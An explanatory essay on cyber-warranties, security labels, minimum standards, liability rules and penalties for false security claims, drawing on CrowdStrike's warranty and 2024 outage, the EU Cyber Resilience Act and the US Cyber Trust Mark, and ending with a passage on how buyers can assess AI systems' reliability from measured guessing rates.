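*Cyber-Warranties as a Quality Signal for Information Security Products* (Woods and Simpson, 2018) models what a buyer can learn from a warranty's terms. Each customer risks a fixed loss *L*. The chance of that loss, *b*, falls as the vendor spends more on security, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The vendor sets a price *P* and promises to repay a share *w* of the loss. Customers can see the price and the share promised, but not how much the vendor spends on security. Without a warranty, competition drives that spending to zero.

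A vendor should not accept a price *P* below what it expects to pay out, which is *b* × *w* × *L*. The breach rate *b* is therefore at most *P* divided by the promised payout, *w* × *L*. A buyer can calculate this limit without knowing the vendor's costs, but it can be loose. In the running example, a $300,000 product with a $2 million payout could have a breach rate of up to 15%, which does not rule out the insecure product. The payout would have to exceed $3 million to rule it out.

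Buyers can learn more by asking what additional coverage costs. If a vendor will raise its payout from $1 million to $2 million for another $20,000 a year, it seems to expect to pay in about 2% of years. If it wants $100,000, it seems to expect to pay in about 10%. Woods and Simpson considered this the most powerful inference. The estimate may be too high, however, because a vendor that dislikes risk will charge more than it expects to pay. Security vendors usually include the warranty at no extra charge, so buyers see this price only if they ask for it.

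A buyer who also knows how security spending affects breaches can use the price and coverage to calculate the least the vendor must have spent on security to make the offer worthwhile. If the vendor committed to the warranty first and then chose its spending to maximize profit, the buyer can calculate the exact amount.

The next table shows the second calculation, using figures from one of Woods and Simpson's illustrations, read as thousands of dollars. The loss is $500,000, and its probability is 50% if the vendor spends nothing on security and 0.5/(1 + 0.9*z*) if it spends *z* thousand dollars. The last column adds the customer's uncovered losses to the vendor's break-even price, which includes $5,000 of other costs.

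| Share of the loss covered | Vendor's most profitable spending on security | Chance of a loss | Customer's total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 50% | $255,000 |
| 4% | $2,200 | 17% | $91,000 |
| 25% | $7,200 | 6.7% | $46,000 |
| 100% | $15,600 | 3.3% | $37,000 |

A warranty that covers a quarter of the loss achieves about 96% of the saving from one that covers all of it. These figures favor partial coverage because the first few thousand dollars of spending achieve so much. Still, they suggest that a warranty can improve a product considerably while leaving most of the loss with the customer. A real vendor also has a stronger incentive to improve its product, because it spends once and sells to many customers.

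Real contracts list the events and expenses they cover, rather than covering a fixed share of any loss, so buyers have to estimate how much of their risk those events and expenses represent.

### What the contracts cover

Woods and Moore searched for warranties on security products and found 15. Ten covered only the repair or replacement of a defective product. A firewall maker that replaces a faulty box after a breach loses only the price of the box, which is unlikely to deter a vendor of bad firewalls.

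The other five covered some of the costs of an attack, up to limits of between $10,000 and $5 million. Four paid for expenses such as investigators, legal advice and notifying customers, and one paid only ransoms. None covered regulators' fines or claims by third parties.

The exclusions varied widely. A backup provider refused to pay for breaches caused by weak or stolen passwords. A firm that reviewed source code covered only publicly known flaws, which is reasonable because its reviewers could not have checked for others. A monitoring company covered only attacks by advanced persistent threats, the industry's term for skilled, patient groups such as state hackers. Woods and Moore found this harder to justify, because ordinary attacks are more common and presumably easier to detect. They concluded that warranties moved too little risk to vendors to fix the market, but that the fine print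 was useful because it showed what each product could not do.

CrowdStrike's warranty shows how far the terms can fall short of the announcement. CrowdStrike's *Taking Protection to a New Level* (2018) promised a $1 million warranty with its most comprehensive product at no charge. In a later version of the contract, CrowdStrike (2021) offered that sum only to customers with more than 10,000 devices. Customers with fewer than 5,000 could claim at most $100,000 a year, or about $20 a device for a customer with almost 5,000. The contract excluded lost business and the cost of restoring data.

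For example, ransomware might cost a company with 4,000 computers $1 million: $600,000 in lost business, $200,000 to restore data, and $200,000 for investigators, lawyers and letters to customers. The warranty would cover only the last $200,000, and the cap would reduce the payment to $100,000, a tenth of the loss, even if the company met every condition.

Conditions reduce other payment limits in similar ways. Woods and Wolff found that Rubrik, a backup company, offered its $5 million warranty only to customers storing at least 5 petabytes of data. Customers storing 0.5 petabytes or less got $250,000. Two vendors of endpoint products limited payment to $1,000 per infected machine, so a customer needed 1,000 infected machines to collect $1 million.

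Some newer warranties are broader. The security company ESET offers one, run by Cysurance, that pays up to $100,000 for lost income and $500,000 for legal liability. It pays for legal liability only after customers have used up any other cover they have.

### Whether better products carry warranties

In the 2023 paper accompanying his talk on software liability, Woods counted 14 warranties announced since 2014 and tested whether products with warranties were better. He collected 13,600 customer ratings of 31 endpoint products from the research firm Gartner. The five products with warranties averaged 4.81 stars out of five, and the others averaged 4.46.

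This evidence is weaker than the number of ratings suggests. Thousands of customers rated the same few products, so the comparison is between five products and 26 others. The five may differ from the rest in age, price or typical customer.

Ratings are also a poor measure of protection because customers can hardly judge it. Woods acknowledged that ratings also reflect things like customer service. For breaches alone to explain the gap, the breach rate would have to be about nine percentage points higher among customers of products without warranties, even if every breached customer gave one star instead of five. It seems more likely that much of the gap comes from qualities customers can see.

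Woods worked for both the University of Edinburgh and Coalition, a cyber insurer whose policies compete with warranties, so his fairly favorable conclusion about warranties did not obviously serve Coalition. His criticism of warranties in a 2024 article by Coalition suited the company better.

Few products carry a security warranty. Even in the endpoint market, where warranties were most common, products with one received 23% of the ratings. Woods found none for ordinary software such as accounting programs, although attackers target that too.

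### Careless customers and disputed causes

A warranty that makes the vendor more careful can also lead the customer to take less care. A customer that would lose $3 million in a breach might save $20,000 a year by neglecting updates, which raises its annual chance of a breach from 2% to 4%. If the warranty pays $2.5 million, the customer bears only $500,000 of the loss, so neglect adds $10,000 a year to its expected losses, less than the $20,000 it saves. Updating saves the customer money only if it bears more than $1 million of the loss. With these numbers, only a payout between $1.8 million and $2 million would both deter insecure sellers and keep customers careful.

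Vendors usually deal with this problem by imposing conditions. CrowdStrike's contract required customers to keep their settings at a specified level at all times and to run a recent version of its software. Rubrik required regular health checks, encryption and a second proof of identity for every account. These conditions can improve security, but they also give the vendor more grounds to refuse a claim. A customer with a 95% chance of meeting each of 20 independent conditions has a 36% chance of meeting them all.

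Even a careful customer may have trouble proving which product failed. Woods noted that investigators often do not identify a single cause, because attacks pass through several systems, and that companies that fear lawsuits have reason to obscure what happened. Contracts reduce the problem by listing the events they cover, but a customer with several warranties may still find that none of them covers an attack. For example, an attacker might steal a password, enter through an unprotected laptop and then encrypt a protected server. CrowdStrike's contract excluded attacks that came from an unprotected part of the customer's network, and the backup provider in Woods and Moore's sample excluded stolen passwords, so a company with both warranties could have received nothing. Woods also noted that one attack could instead trigger two payments.

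### Who pays, and how often

Many vendors buy insurance to cover their warranties. This reassures customers that the money exists, but it can weaken the signal. For a $2 million payout, the expected cost is $40,000 for the secure product and $200,000 for the insecure one. An insurer that cannot tell the products apart and expects equal numbers of each would need to charge $120,000. At that premium, the insecure seller earns $80,000 with the warranty and $20,000 without it, so it is no longer deterred from offering one. The secure seller would lose money at that premium and would have to bear the risk itself.

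If the insurer examines each product and sets the premium accordingly, the warranty is informative again, although the buyer then relies on the insurer's judgment and its willingness to pay claims. Under its 2021 contract, CrowdStrike owed the customer nothing if its insurer refused the claim, and the customer was not a party to the insurance policy.

An uninsured vendor may be unable to honor its warranty. A company with $10 million that has promised $2 million to each of 1,000 customers can pay only five of them in full. Because its customers all run the same software, one flaw could lead to hundreds of claims at once. A vendor that expects to go bankrupt in that case loses little by promising more.

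There is very little evidence that vendors pay warranty claims. Woods and Wolff found little data on payouts, which vendors, unlike insurers, do not have to report. At a security conference, a salesperson proudly told one of them that the company had never paid a claim. Woods and Wolff thought it implausible that no customer of a vendor that size had had a security incident.

According to Coalition's *The Unrealized Vision of Cyber Warranties*, CrowdStrike's chief executive, George Kurtz, said in 2022 that the company had paid no claims in the four years since it announced its warranty. CrowdStrike's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note in the annual report it filed in March 2026, states that the company had incurred no material costs from its warranties and similar promises. It could still have made small payments, since only a large sum would be material to a company of its size.

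A record without payouts could come from an excellent product or a narrow warranty. Suppose a vendor has had 100 customers under warranty for four years, and 2% of customers suffer a breach each year. If the warranty covers every breach, the chance of no payout is about 1 in 3,000. If it covers only one breach in ten, the chance is 45%. To tell the two explanations apart, buyers would need to know how many claims the vendor refused.

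Warranties may also disappear before customers need them. Coalition found that four of the six warranties that vendors announced before 2020 seemed to have disappeared by 2024. It also reported that 6.6% of large businesses made a cyber insurance claim in 2023. At that rate, a large business has about a 29% chance of making a claim within five years, so most customers would not have used a five-year warranty.

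### CrowdStrike's faulty update

On July 19, 2024, CrowdStrike released a faulty update to its Falcon software that crashed more than 8 million Windows computers. CrowdStrike's breach warranty, at least under the 2021 terms, would not have applied, because it covered only unauthorized access by an outsider. Customers had to rely on their ordinary contracts, their own insurance or the courts.

Those contracts probably offered little. Most security vendors' contracts exclude or cap damages of this kind, Ilia Kolochenko, a security executive and lawyer, told Security Management. Delta Air Lines canceled 7,000 flights and put its lost revenue and extra costs at $550 million, less $50 million saved on fuel, according to Gizmodo. Delta sued CrowdStrike in Georgia. CrowdStrike's lawyer expected the court to find the case weak or cap the damages at a few million dollars, 2LT International News reported.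 A $5 million award would cover 1% of Delta's $500 million net loss.

Delta argued that CrowdStrike would have found the error if it had tested the update on a single computer. AirlineGeeks' *Judge Says Delta Can Sue Company Linked to 2024 Computer Outage* reports that the judge let Delta pursue a gross negligence claim on this basis, and also let it pursue a claim of computer trespass. The judge had not decided whether the allegations were true, and the two sides were still gathering evidence in March 2026.

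Insurance Business' *United Airlines says Homesite alone refused to pay its CrowdStrike claim* (2026) describes United's lawsuit against one of its own insurers. United put its covered loss at $113.7 million, of which it had to bear the first $50 million. It said that seven insurers had paid their full limits and that only Homesite had refused to pay its $5 million share. CrowdStrike is not a defendant in the case.

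Homesite had gone to court the day before with a different account. Romero (2026) reports in *Homesite asks court to rule United's CrowdStrike claim isn't covered* that Homesite alleged United had already recovered some of its losses from third parties and was trying to collect twice. Homesite also disputed that the law had required all of United's payments to stranded passengers. Even a customer with $200 million of insurance could end up arguing over what its policy covered.

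CrowdStrike also offered customers what it called commitment packages. Under its published terms, customers who accepted gave up all claims over the outage and agreed to keep the agreement confidential. That may have been a sensible bargain for many of them, but the confidentiality makes it hard for later buyers to find out how the company treated those customers.

The outage still cost CrowdStrike about $178 million over two financial years, after insurance, according to its accounts. This is less than a third of what Delta and United together say they lost, and it includes legal and other costs as well as any compensation. CrowdStrike said its settlement offers to customers, apart from the packages, were immaterial and entirely covered by insurance. The risk of such expenses, and of losing customers, gives a vendor some reason to test its updates, but much less than bearing the full loss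 would.

### How to read the terms

A buyer with the contract and rough figures for its own risks can estimate in an hour or two what a warranty is worth as a signal.

1. Get the full contract, since the announcement usually gives only the highest limit. Find the limit for a customer of the buyer's size, and any lower limits for ransoms or for each machine.
2. Write down four or five incidents that the company fears, such as a stolen password, an infected laptop outside the protected network or a faulty update from the vendor. Check each against the definitions and exclusions, and estimate what share of the total risk qualifies.
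3. List the likely costs of an incident that qualifies, cross out those the contract excludes, and apply the limit. The result is the real payout.
4. Multiply the real payout by the share from step 2 and divide by the price of the product. If a $100,000 product pays $400,000 after one incident in four, the answer is 1. In the running example, it had to be at least 6 to deter an insecure seller. That threshold depends on breach rates and profit margins, but a result near 1 is a weak signal on most assumptions.
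5. Check whether the company meets the conditions now, and ask the vendor to confirm it in writing. Deadlines matter too. CrowdStrike's contract allowed three days to report an incident the customer had discovered, and ESET requires a report to Cysurance within 48 hours.
6. Ask what it would cost to double the payout, and divide the extra price by the extra payout. This gives a rough upper estimate of how often the vendor expects to pay. A vendor that will not sell more coverage at any price may doubt its product, or may simply be unable to insure the risk.
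7. Ask how many customers had the warranty last year, how many made claims and how many the vendor paid. If it paid none, ask why it refused the others.
8. Find out who pays if the vendor's insurer refuses, and what rights the customer gives up by accepting. CrowdStrike's contract made the warranty the customer's only remedy for the incidents it covered, so a customer could be worse off with it than without it.

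## Choosing between labels, minimum standards and liability

Makers of poor products can usually avoid tests, certificates and warranties, because most of these are voluntary. Governments can intervene by organizing labels that inform buyers, setting minimum standards that keep the worst products off the market, or making sellers pay for the harm their products cause.

Suppose 100 companies each want one product from the running example. Sixty would pay $300,000 for a secure product, but the other 40 would pay only $190,000, which is less than the $200,000 it costs to supply. All 100 would pay $120,000 for an insecure product, which costs $100,000 to supply. The table shows the total value created under an ideal version of each policy. In the last column, each insecure product also does $30,000 of harm to outsiders, for instance by giving attackers a way into other companies.

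| Policy | Value if only buyers are at risk | Value if outsiders are also at risk |
|---|---|---|
| None | $2.0 million | −$1.0 million |
| A label that every buyer trusts | $6.8 million | $5.6 million |
| A ban on insecure products | $6.0 million | $6.0 million |
| Liability for all harm | $6.8 million | $6.0 million |

With no policy, makers skip the security work and everyone buys an insecure product. A trusted label lets each company buy the version that suits it. Banning the insecure version costs $20,000 of value for each of the 40 companies that would pay only $190,000 for the secure one, or $800,000 in total. But a ban does better than a label when outsiders are at risk, because a label gives those 40 companies no reason to consider the risk to others.

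Liability does at least as well as the others in both columns, but it requires the most of victims. Each one has to notice the harm, trace it to the product and collect compensation.

### Singapore's graded label and the US Cyber Trust Mark

Singapore's Cyber Security Agency launched a four-level label for connected household devices in October 2020. At level one, the maker declares that the device meets basic requirements, such as having no shared default password and receiving software updates. At level two, the maker also declares that it considered security throughout development. At level three, an approved laboratory analyzes the software for flaws, and at level four, the laboratory also tries to break into the device. The scheme began as voluntary for other devices, but Singapore made the label compulsory for home Wi-Fi routers in 2021.

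Unlike a pass-or-fail label, a graded label gives makers a reason to do more than the minimum. But the first two levels rely on the maker's own declaration, which a careless maker can give as easily as a careful one unless somebody punishes false declarations. The levels also partly reflect how thoroughly someone has examined the device, so a device at the first level may be as secure as one at the fourth whose maker paid for the tests.

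The US Cyber Trust Mark is a voluntary pass-or-fail label that shoppers cannot use yet. The Biden administration announced it in July 2023, and the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) set up the program's framework in 2024. Broadband Breakfast's *FCC Picks ioXt Alliance to Head Cyber Trust Mark Program* (2026) reports that UL Solutions, the company chosen to lead the program, withdrew in December 2025 after the FCC's chairman investigated the company's connections to China. In April 2026 the FCC replaced it with the ioXt Alliance, a nonprofit that certifies connected devices. The FCC's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Selects ioXt Alliance* (2026) states that the government will not pay for this work and that the organizations that issue the labels will share the cost.

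*FCC Moves to Implement IoT Labeling Cyber Trust Mark Program*, an October 2026 alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the FCC aims to put labels on products in 2027. The agency still has to decide which security measures a product needs and how laboratories will check them. Under its latest proposals, makers would have to renew certification every three years. Each label would carry a code linking to details such as how long the maker promises security support. The FCC is also considering more frequent checks for baby monitors, home cameras and products for children, according to *FCC weighs three-year security renewals for Cyber Trust Mark products* (2026). Comments are due by December 23.

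### Whether labels change what people buy

*The impact of IoT security labelling on consumer product choice* (Johnson, Blythe and colleagues, 2020) tested three kinds of label on 3,000 British adults, of whom 2,918 passed the attention checks. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of seven labels. Each participant then made 20 imaginary purchases, choosing one of three versions of a device or none. The versions differed in price, features and whether they carried a label.

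The table gives the average odds ratio for each label across four devices. The last column converts that ratio into a rough chance that a shopper would choose the labeled device over an otherwise identical one without a label.

| Label | Odds ratio | Chance of choosing the labeled device |
|---|---|---|
| Detailed label with good features and a security icon | 5.46 | 85% |
| Detailed label with good features | 5.21 | 84% |
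| Grade A | 3.56 | 78% |
| Seal of approval | 3.09 | 76% |
| Grade D | 2.22 | 69% |
| Detailed label with poor features | 2.09 | 68% |
| Grade G, the worst | 0.84 | 46% |

Premium features had a larger effect than any label, with an average odds ratio of 11.8. Even so, the choices implied that the most effective label would lead people to pay about £42 more for a £100 camera and £91 more for a £351 television.

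Less encouragingly, the lower half of the table shows that participants preferred a device whose label disclosed a short support period and data sharing with other companies to one with no label. They may have taken the label itself as a good sign. Each person saw only one kind of label, so the experiment does not show how well shoppers would choose between a device labelled A and one labelled D on the same shelf.

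People asked about imaginary purchases tend to overstate what they would pay. Johnson and colleagues warned participants about this, but the participants still had no money at stake. *Are Consumers Willing to Pay for Security and Privacy of IoT Devices?* (Emami-Naeini, Dheenadhayalan and colleagues, 2023) used choices that seemed to have real financial consequences. The researchers told 180 Americans that they would receive a discount coupon for a new $60 device, and that the model and the size of the discount would depend on their answers. A participant who wanted the more secure model had to accept a smaller discount. The device did not exist, as the researchers later explained, and they paid each participant $10 instead.

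The first 130 participants judged improvements one at a time. They would pay about $12 more for automatic security updates than for no updates, but no more for a login that needs a second proof of identity than for a password alone. They thought the second proof was safer but a nuisance. The other 50 compared whole labels for a smart speaker. They would pay about $34 more for a speaker with the most protective label than for one that disclosed nothing, and about $23 more for one that disclosed nothing than for one with the least protective label.

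These premiums are large for a $60 device, and they are somewhat inconsistent. Someone who would pay $34 to go from no information to the best label, and $23 to go from the worst label to no information, should pay about $57 to go from the worst to the best, but the direct comparison gave $38. The list of prices stopped at $45, which may explain part of the gap. The 50 participants were also unusually well prepared, because the study kept only people who already wanted a smart speaker and had passed a quiz on the label's terms. In the first part of the study, 60% of participants' definitions of "no access control" were wrong. Most of the people who got it wrong thought it meant that the manufacturer could not control the device, when it meant that anyone could use it.

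Evidence from real sales is scarcer. *IoT Market Dynamics* (Vetrivel, Bouwmeester and colleagues, 2024) compared sales at a large Dutch online shop with security and privacy ratings from a consumer association, which had tested 469 cameras, printers, speakers and watches. Devices rated 1.5 points higher on a ten-point scale had 56% higher sales, after adjusting for price and other factors. The relationship was weaker for more expensive devices.

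This does not show that shoppers were rewarding security. The shop's customer ratings were unrelated to the experts' security ratings, so it is unclear how most buyers would have known which devices were secure. Well-known brands may both sell more and employ better engineers. Devices with complete information about security updates sold 69% more, but makers who supply that information may also do other things well. Dutch online shops have displayed such information since 2020 under a government mandate, yet only 4.3% of the product links studied had it in full on both shops the researchers checked.

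The best design is also uncertain. In Johnson and colleagues' survey, 47% of participants thought the detailed label would help them most, and 41% chose the grades. But *Comparing the Use and Usefulness of Four IoT Security Labels* (Caven, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) found that its 500 participants expected to prefer detailed labels, then shifted toward simpler ones once they had to compare products. A grade on the box, with a code linking to the details, would serve both buyers who want detail and those who want a simple label.

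### Why a voluntary label may miss the worst products

In theory, even a voluntary label can expose poor products, but only if buyers assume the worst about any device without one. Every maker except the worst will then want a label, an effect economists call unraveling.

Suppose equal numbers of cameras are worth $40, $60, $80 and $100 to someone who knows their quality. If buyers treat an unlabeled camera as an average one, they will pay $70 for it. The makers of the $80 and $100 cameras then use the label, while the makers of the $40 and $60 cameras leave it off and collect $30 and $10 more than their cameras are worth.

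Emami-Naeini and colleagues found that many participants assumed a device with no security information was about as secure as others on the market. Withholding that information was therefore worth about $23 to the maker of a poorly secured speaker. Emami-Naeini recommended a compulsory label for this reason, according to Duke Today's *Smart Devices* (2023).

Even with a compulsory label, insecure devices could still harm people who didn't buy them, and shoppers may ignore the label when they don't expect to be the victims. *Security Update Labels* (2019) cites a survey in which people considered security important when buying a home camera or thermostat but not when buying a smart toothbrush. Attackers can use a device to reach other people's systems even if its owner isn't worried about its security.

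### Leland's case for minimum standards

Hayne Leland's *Quacks, Lemons, and Licensing* (1979) showed that a minimum standard can help a market in which buyers cannot judge quality. Removing the worst products raises average quality, so buyers will pay more, and the higher price brings better sellers back.

In Akerlof's used-car market, a car's quality is its worth to its owner, and quality is spread evenly from 0 to 2. No cars sold, even though buyers valued each car at 1.5 times its quality. If the government bans cars below quality *m*, the cars on sale at a price *p* of up to 2 range in quality from *m* to *p*. Their average quality is (*m* + *p*)/2, which buyers value at 0.75(*m* + *p*). That is at least *p* if *p* is no more than 3*m*, so trade becomes possible.

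| Minimum quality | Price | Cars that sell | Share of the possible gains from trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | None | 0% |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 to 1.5 | 50% |
| 0.67 | 2 | 0.67 to 2 | 89% |
| 1 | 2.25 | 1 to 2 | 75% |

A standard of 0.67 is the best available. A lower one leaves so many poor cars in the market that owners of the best cars stay away, and a higher one bans cars that buyers would have been glad to have. Sellers may still prefer a higher standard. Raising it from 0.67 to 1 would exclude a quarter of the remaining sellers, but the other three-quarters would get a higher price. Leland warned that an industry allowed to set its own standard may set it too high.

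In Leland's model, a minimum standard is more likely to help when better quality is cheap to supply and when buyers care a lot about quality, place little value on poor products and do not cut their purchases much as prices rise. The case for banning shared default passwords is therefore strong, since giving each device its own password costs very little. The case for requiring every maker to spend $100,000 on security reviews is weaker. If the only alternative is to do nothing, and insecure products harm no one except their buyers, the ban in the running example is worthwhile only if more than 20% of buyers would pay $300,000 for the secure product.

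A minimum standard also deals with the race to market, but it gives makers no reason to exceed the minimum, and the regulator has to be able to check compliance. Grigg's argument suggests that regulators can check whether a maker tested its product much more easily than whether the product will withstand next year's attacks.

### The British and European rules

The UK's rules for connected consumer products, which took effect on April 29, 2024, are modest. Makers may not use a shared or easily guessed default password. They must publish a way to report security flaws and state how long they will provide security updates. The government can fine a company up to £10 million or 4% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

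Only the password rule sets a standard for the device itself. The rule on updates works more like a compulsory label, because makers must publish how long they will provide updates but there is no minimum period. A maker that promises one year complies as fully as one that promises ten, and shoppers have to notice the difference.

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act goes much further and covers most hardware and software that can connect to a device or network. It applies in stages:

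- Since September 11, 2026, makers have had to warn the authorities within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw in their product, and to send a fuller report within 72 hours.
- From December 11, 2027, new products must have secure default settings and no known exploitable flaws when they go on sale. Makers must assess the risks, test regularly, and fix flaws for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter.

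Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

For most products, the maker checks and declares compliance itself. The Act is stricter with security products. Makers of antivirus software and password managers may assess their own products only if they follow approved standards, and makers of firewalls and intrusion detection systems need an outside assessment. That seems the right order of priority, because firewall customers are paying for protection they can't check. But requiring an outside assessment also brings back the problem of makers choosing and paying their own examiners.

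The reporting duty may be as useful as the standards, because the authorities will learn which products attackers are exploiting across Europe. No single customer has this information. The authorities could share it with buyers, but the Act does not require them to publish every report.

### Europe's new product liability rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove only that the software was defective and caused the damage, not that the maker was careless. Makers can't use license terms to exclude this liability. They are just as liable if a hacker exploited the defect, and a maker's failure to supply security updates can make a product defective.

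The directive also makes it easier for victims to prove that a product was defective. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and will presume a defect if the maker refuses. It will also presume a defect if the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent the kind of damage the victim suffered. A breach of the Cyber Resilience Act could therefore help a victim win compensation as well as lead to a fine.

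However, the directive lets only individuals claim compensation, and only for injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It excludes property and data used purely for work. A family could claim if a flaw in a smart heater started a fire or if an attacker erased the family's photographs. A company that lost $3 million in sales to ransomware could not claim, nor could an airline that canceled flights because its security software crashed. The business buyers in the running example still depend on their contracts and national law.

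Liability of this kind also requires damage that the victim notices. A fire is obvious, but someone whose home camera has been leaking footage for a year may never find out. Even if they do, the directive does not cover loss of privacy alone.

### The American debate over a duty of care

American law protects software makers more. *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (Musser, 2025) describes their position as near-immunity. People generally have a duty to avoid causing physical harm through carelessness, but no general duty to avoid causing financial loss, the usual result of faulty software. Contracts then limit what customers can claim.

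*Software Liability and Insurance* (Woods, 2024) describes an insurer that covered a customer's ransomware losses and then sued Accellion, which supplied the customer's file-transfer software, for about $2.4 million. Accellion replied that its contract limited its liability to the fees the customer had paid, about $42,000. The two sides settled without any payment.

A limit like this removes most of the incentive to build secure products. In the running example, the security work costs $100,000 and cuts the yearly chance of a breach from 10% to 2%. If the maker owes the customer its $300,000 fee after a breach, the work saves the maker only $24,000 a year in expected payments. The work would pay for itself within a year only if the maker owed more than $1.25 million per breach, or more than $5 million if customers collected after only one breach in four.

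The US government's 2023 National Cybersecurity Strategy proposed making companies liable if they fail to take reasonable precautions to secure their software. It also proposed a safe harbor, which would protect companies from being sued if they followed a set of practices. *Design questions in the software liability debate* (Hamin, Brackett and colleagues, 2024) describes a safe harbor as a ceiling, because it limits how much the law can demand. The alternative is a floor, a list of practices that count as negligent, with courts free to require more.

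Adding a safe harbor with a weak checklist can leave customers much worse off than liability alone. Suppose a breach costs the customer $3 million and the maker has to pay for it. If an insecure product has a 10% chance of a breach each year, its maker can expect $300,000 a year in claims. Spending $100,000 a year on security cuts the chance to 2% and expected claims to $60,000. The total is then $160,000, so the maker does the work. Now suppose a safe harbor frees the maker from liability if it follows a checklist that costs $30,000 and cuts the chance of a breach only to 8%. The maker follows the checklist and does nothing more, which leaves the customer with an expected loss of $240,000 a year.

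A demanding checklist would avoid this, but someone has to write it and keep it current. Of the 123 articles and papers that Hamin and colleagues reviewed, 34 endorsed basing liability on standards for secure development, and only one explicitly discussed auditing code or penetration testing. The sample was not representative, but it suggests that participants in the debate have paid little attention to how to verify that a company had followed the standard. Without a safe harbor, companies would have to wait years for enough court decisions to establish what counts as reasonable.

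Musser raises a different objection, that almost all the proposals cover only vulnerabilities, the flaws that attackers exploit. The proposals could have made a small Ukrainian software company liable for NotPetya, a Russian-sponsored attack in 2017 that spread through the company's accounting program, although the company could hardly have stopped such skilled attackers. They would not have made CrowdStrike liable for its faulty update in 2024, because no attacker was involved. Each incident cost about $10 billion. Companies liable only for vulnerabilities would also have a reason to rush out poorly tested fixes, which can cause crashes.

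Musser would instead treat software development like a profession. A careless developer would owe damages for any kind of flaw, but only to customers and others close to the contract. Damages would be more predictable, so one mistake would be less likely to destroy a company, but most outsiders would have no claim. A minimum standard would do more to protect strangers from attackers who use someone else's home router against them.

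Many victims would not find it worthwhile to sue even if they had the right. Hamin and colleagues cite a government review in which estimates of the median cost of an incident ran from $50,000 to $250,000, while estimates of the average ran from $400,000 to $7 million. A few enormous losses raise the average, and a typical victim's legal fees could equal much of its loss. Woods argues that insurers should sue on their customers' behalf, and that lawmakers should void the contract terms that stop them. Insurers can spread the legal costs over many cases, and they see which products their customers were using when attackers got in. Insurers such as Coalition, where Woods works, would benefit from this change, but the argument that insurers have useful information is a good one.

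### Penalties for false security claims

Governments can also punish sellers for lying about security. Unlike ordinary liability, this does not require a breach, so it suits a good whose failures buyers rarely see.

The strongest American law of this kind is the False Claims Act, which covers sales to the federal government. A company that knowingly makes a false claim for payment can owe three times the government's loss, plus penalties. A whistleblower who brings a successful case usually receives between 15% and 30% of the money. This rewards the seller's own staff, who are the most likely to know the truth.

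Two settlements from 2025 show how liability for false security claims works. Illumina, which makes machines for reading DNA, agreed to pay $9.8 million to settle allegations that it had sold the government systems with security flaws while claiming to meet security standards. The Justice Department maintained that the claims were false whether or not anyone had broken in. A former employee who brought the case received $1.9 million. MORSECORP, a defense contractor, agreed to pay $4.6 million. It had given itself a security score of 104 out of 110, and an outside consultant later put the score at −142. MORSECORP then left the higher score in the government's records for almost a year.

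In the running example, a maker that passes off an insecure product as secure gains $180,000 on each sale. If it has to pay three times that amount when caught, lying is unprofitable when the chance of being caught is above one in three. If it can settle for twice the amount, the chance has to be above one in two. Those are high rates of detection for a fraud that leaves no visible trace, which is why the whistleblower's reward matters so much.

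Consumers have weaker protection. In 2025 the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) completed a settlement with the web-hosting company GoDaddy. The FTC had accused it of misleading customers about its security for years while lacking basic safeguards. GoDaddy had to set up a proper security program and submit to outside assessments, but it paid no fine. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deception of this kind, only for breaking the resulting order. British law provides for tougher penalties. Since April 2025, the UK's competition authority has been able to fine companies up to 10% of their worldwide turnover for misleading consumers.

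These laws work best against specific statements. A regulator can prove that a drive advertised as encrypted, such as Secustick, is not, but it can hardly disprove a claim of "industry-leading protection". Sellers may respond to stricter enforcement by making vaguer claims, unless buyers or the law insist on precise ones. A compulsory label would help by requiring every maker to state the same kinds of facts.

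Wiley's alert on the Cyber Trust Mark warns manufacturers to weigh the label's benefits against the legal risk of making security claims, because the FCC declined to protect participants from lawsuits. That risk may discourage some honest makers, who could be sued after a breach even if they met every requirement. But it also helps make the label believable, since a maker that lied to get it faces a greater legal risk. Protecting makers that met the requirements, but not those that misled the laboratory, would preserve most of that extra risk for dishonest makers.

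## Working out what can be known about an AI system's safety

A developer that calls an AI system safe could mean that the system does routine work reliably, resists deliberate misuse, or will behave well in rare situations where bad behavior could be catastrophic. These claims differ in who can check them, so a remedy that works for one may fail for another.

| Claim | What the developer can find out | What a buyer can find out |
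|---|---|---|
| It does routine work reliably | Error rates on many kinds of task | Error rates on its own tasks, if it can check the answers |
| It resists misuse | Which known attacks fail | Very little without hiring attackers |
| It behaves well in rare, high-stakes situations | How it behaved in tests and in recorded use | What the developer and outside evaluators publish |

The reliability claim looks like Akerlof's problem, in which the seller knows more than the buyer, although many buyers can assess reliability themselves. The other two claims are closer to the problem Grigg describes, in which neither the seller nor the buyer knows the truth, though a developer still knows which tests it ran and what they found.

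### Measuring routine reliability

Artificial Analysis, an independent firm that tests AI models, measures how often a model guesses when it does not know a fact. The firm found in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. It reported rates of 50% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026).

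Suppose two models each answer 70 of 100 questions correctly. On the other 30, the first guesses 59% of the time and otherwise declines to answer, which gives about 18 wrong answers. The second guesses 4% of the time, which gives about one. About 20% of the first model's answers are wrong, compared with 2% of the second's. Buyers also need to know how many questions a model gets right, because a model that declined every question would never guess.

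A buyer can run a similar test on its own work. A law firm could give a model 300 questions that its lawyers have already answered. If the model's true error rate is 4%, its measured error rate will probably fall between 2% and 6%, so the firm can distinguish it from a model that is wrong 10% of the time. For that firm, reliability is close to a search good. Reliability remains a credence good for someone who asks about a medical symptom and cannot tell a correct answer from a fluent but wrong one.

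### Whether buyers use the information they get

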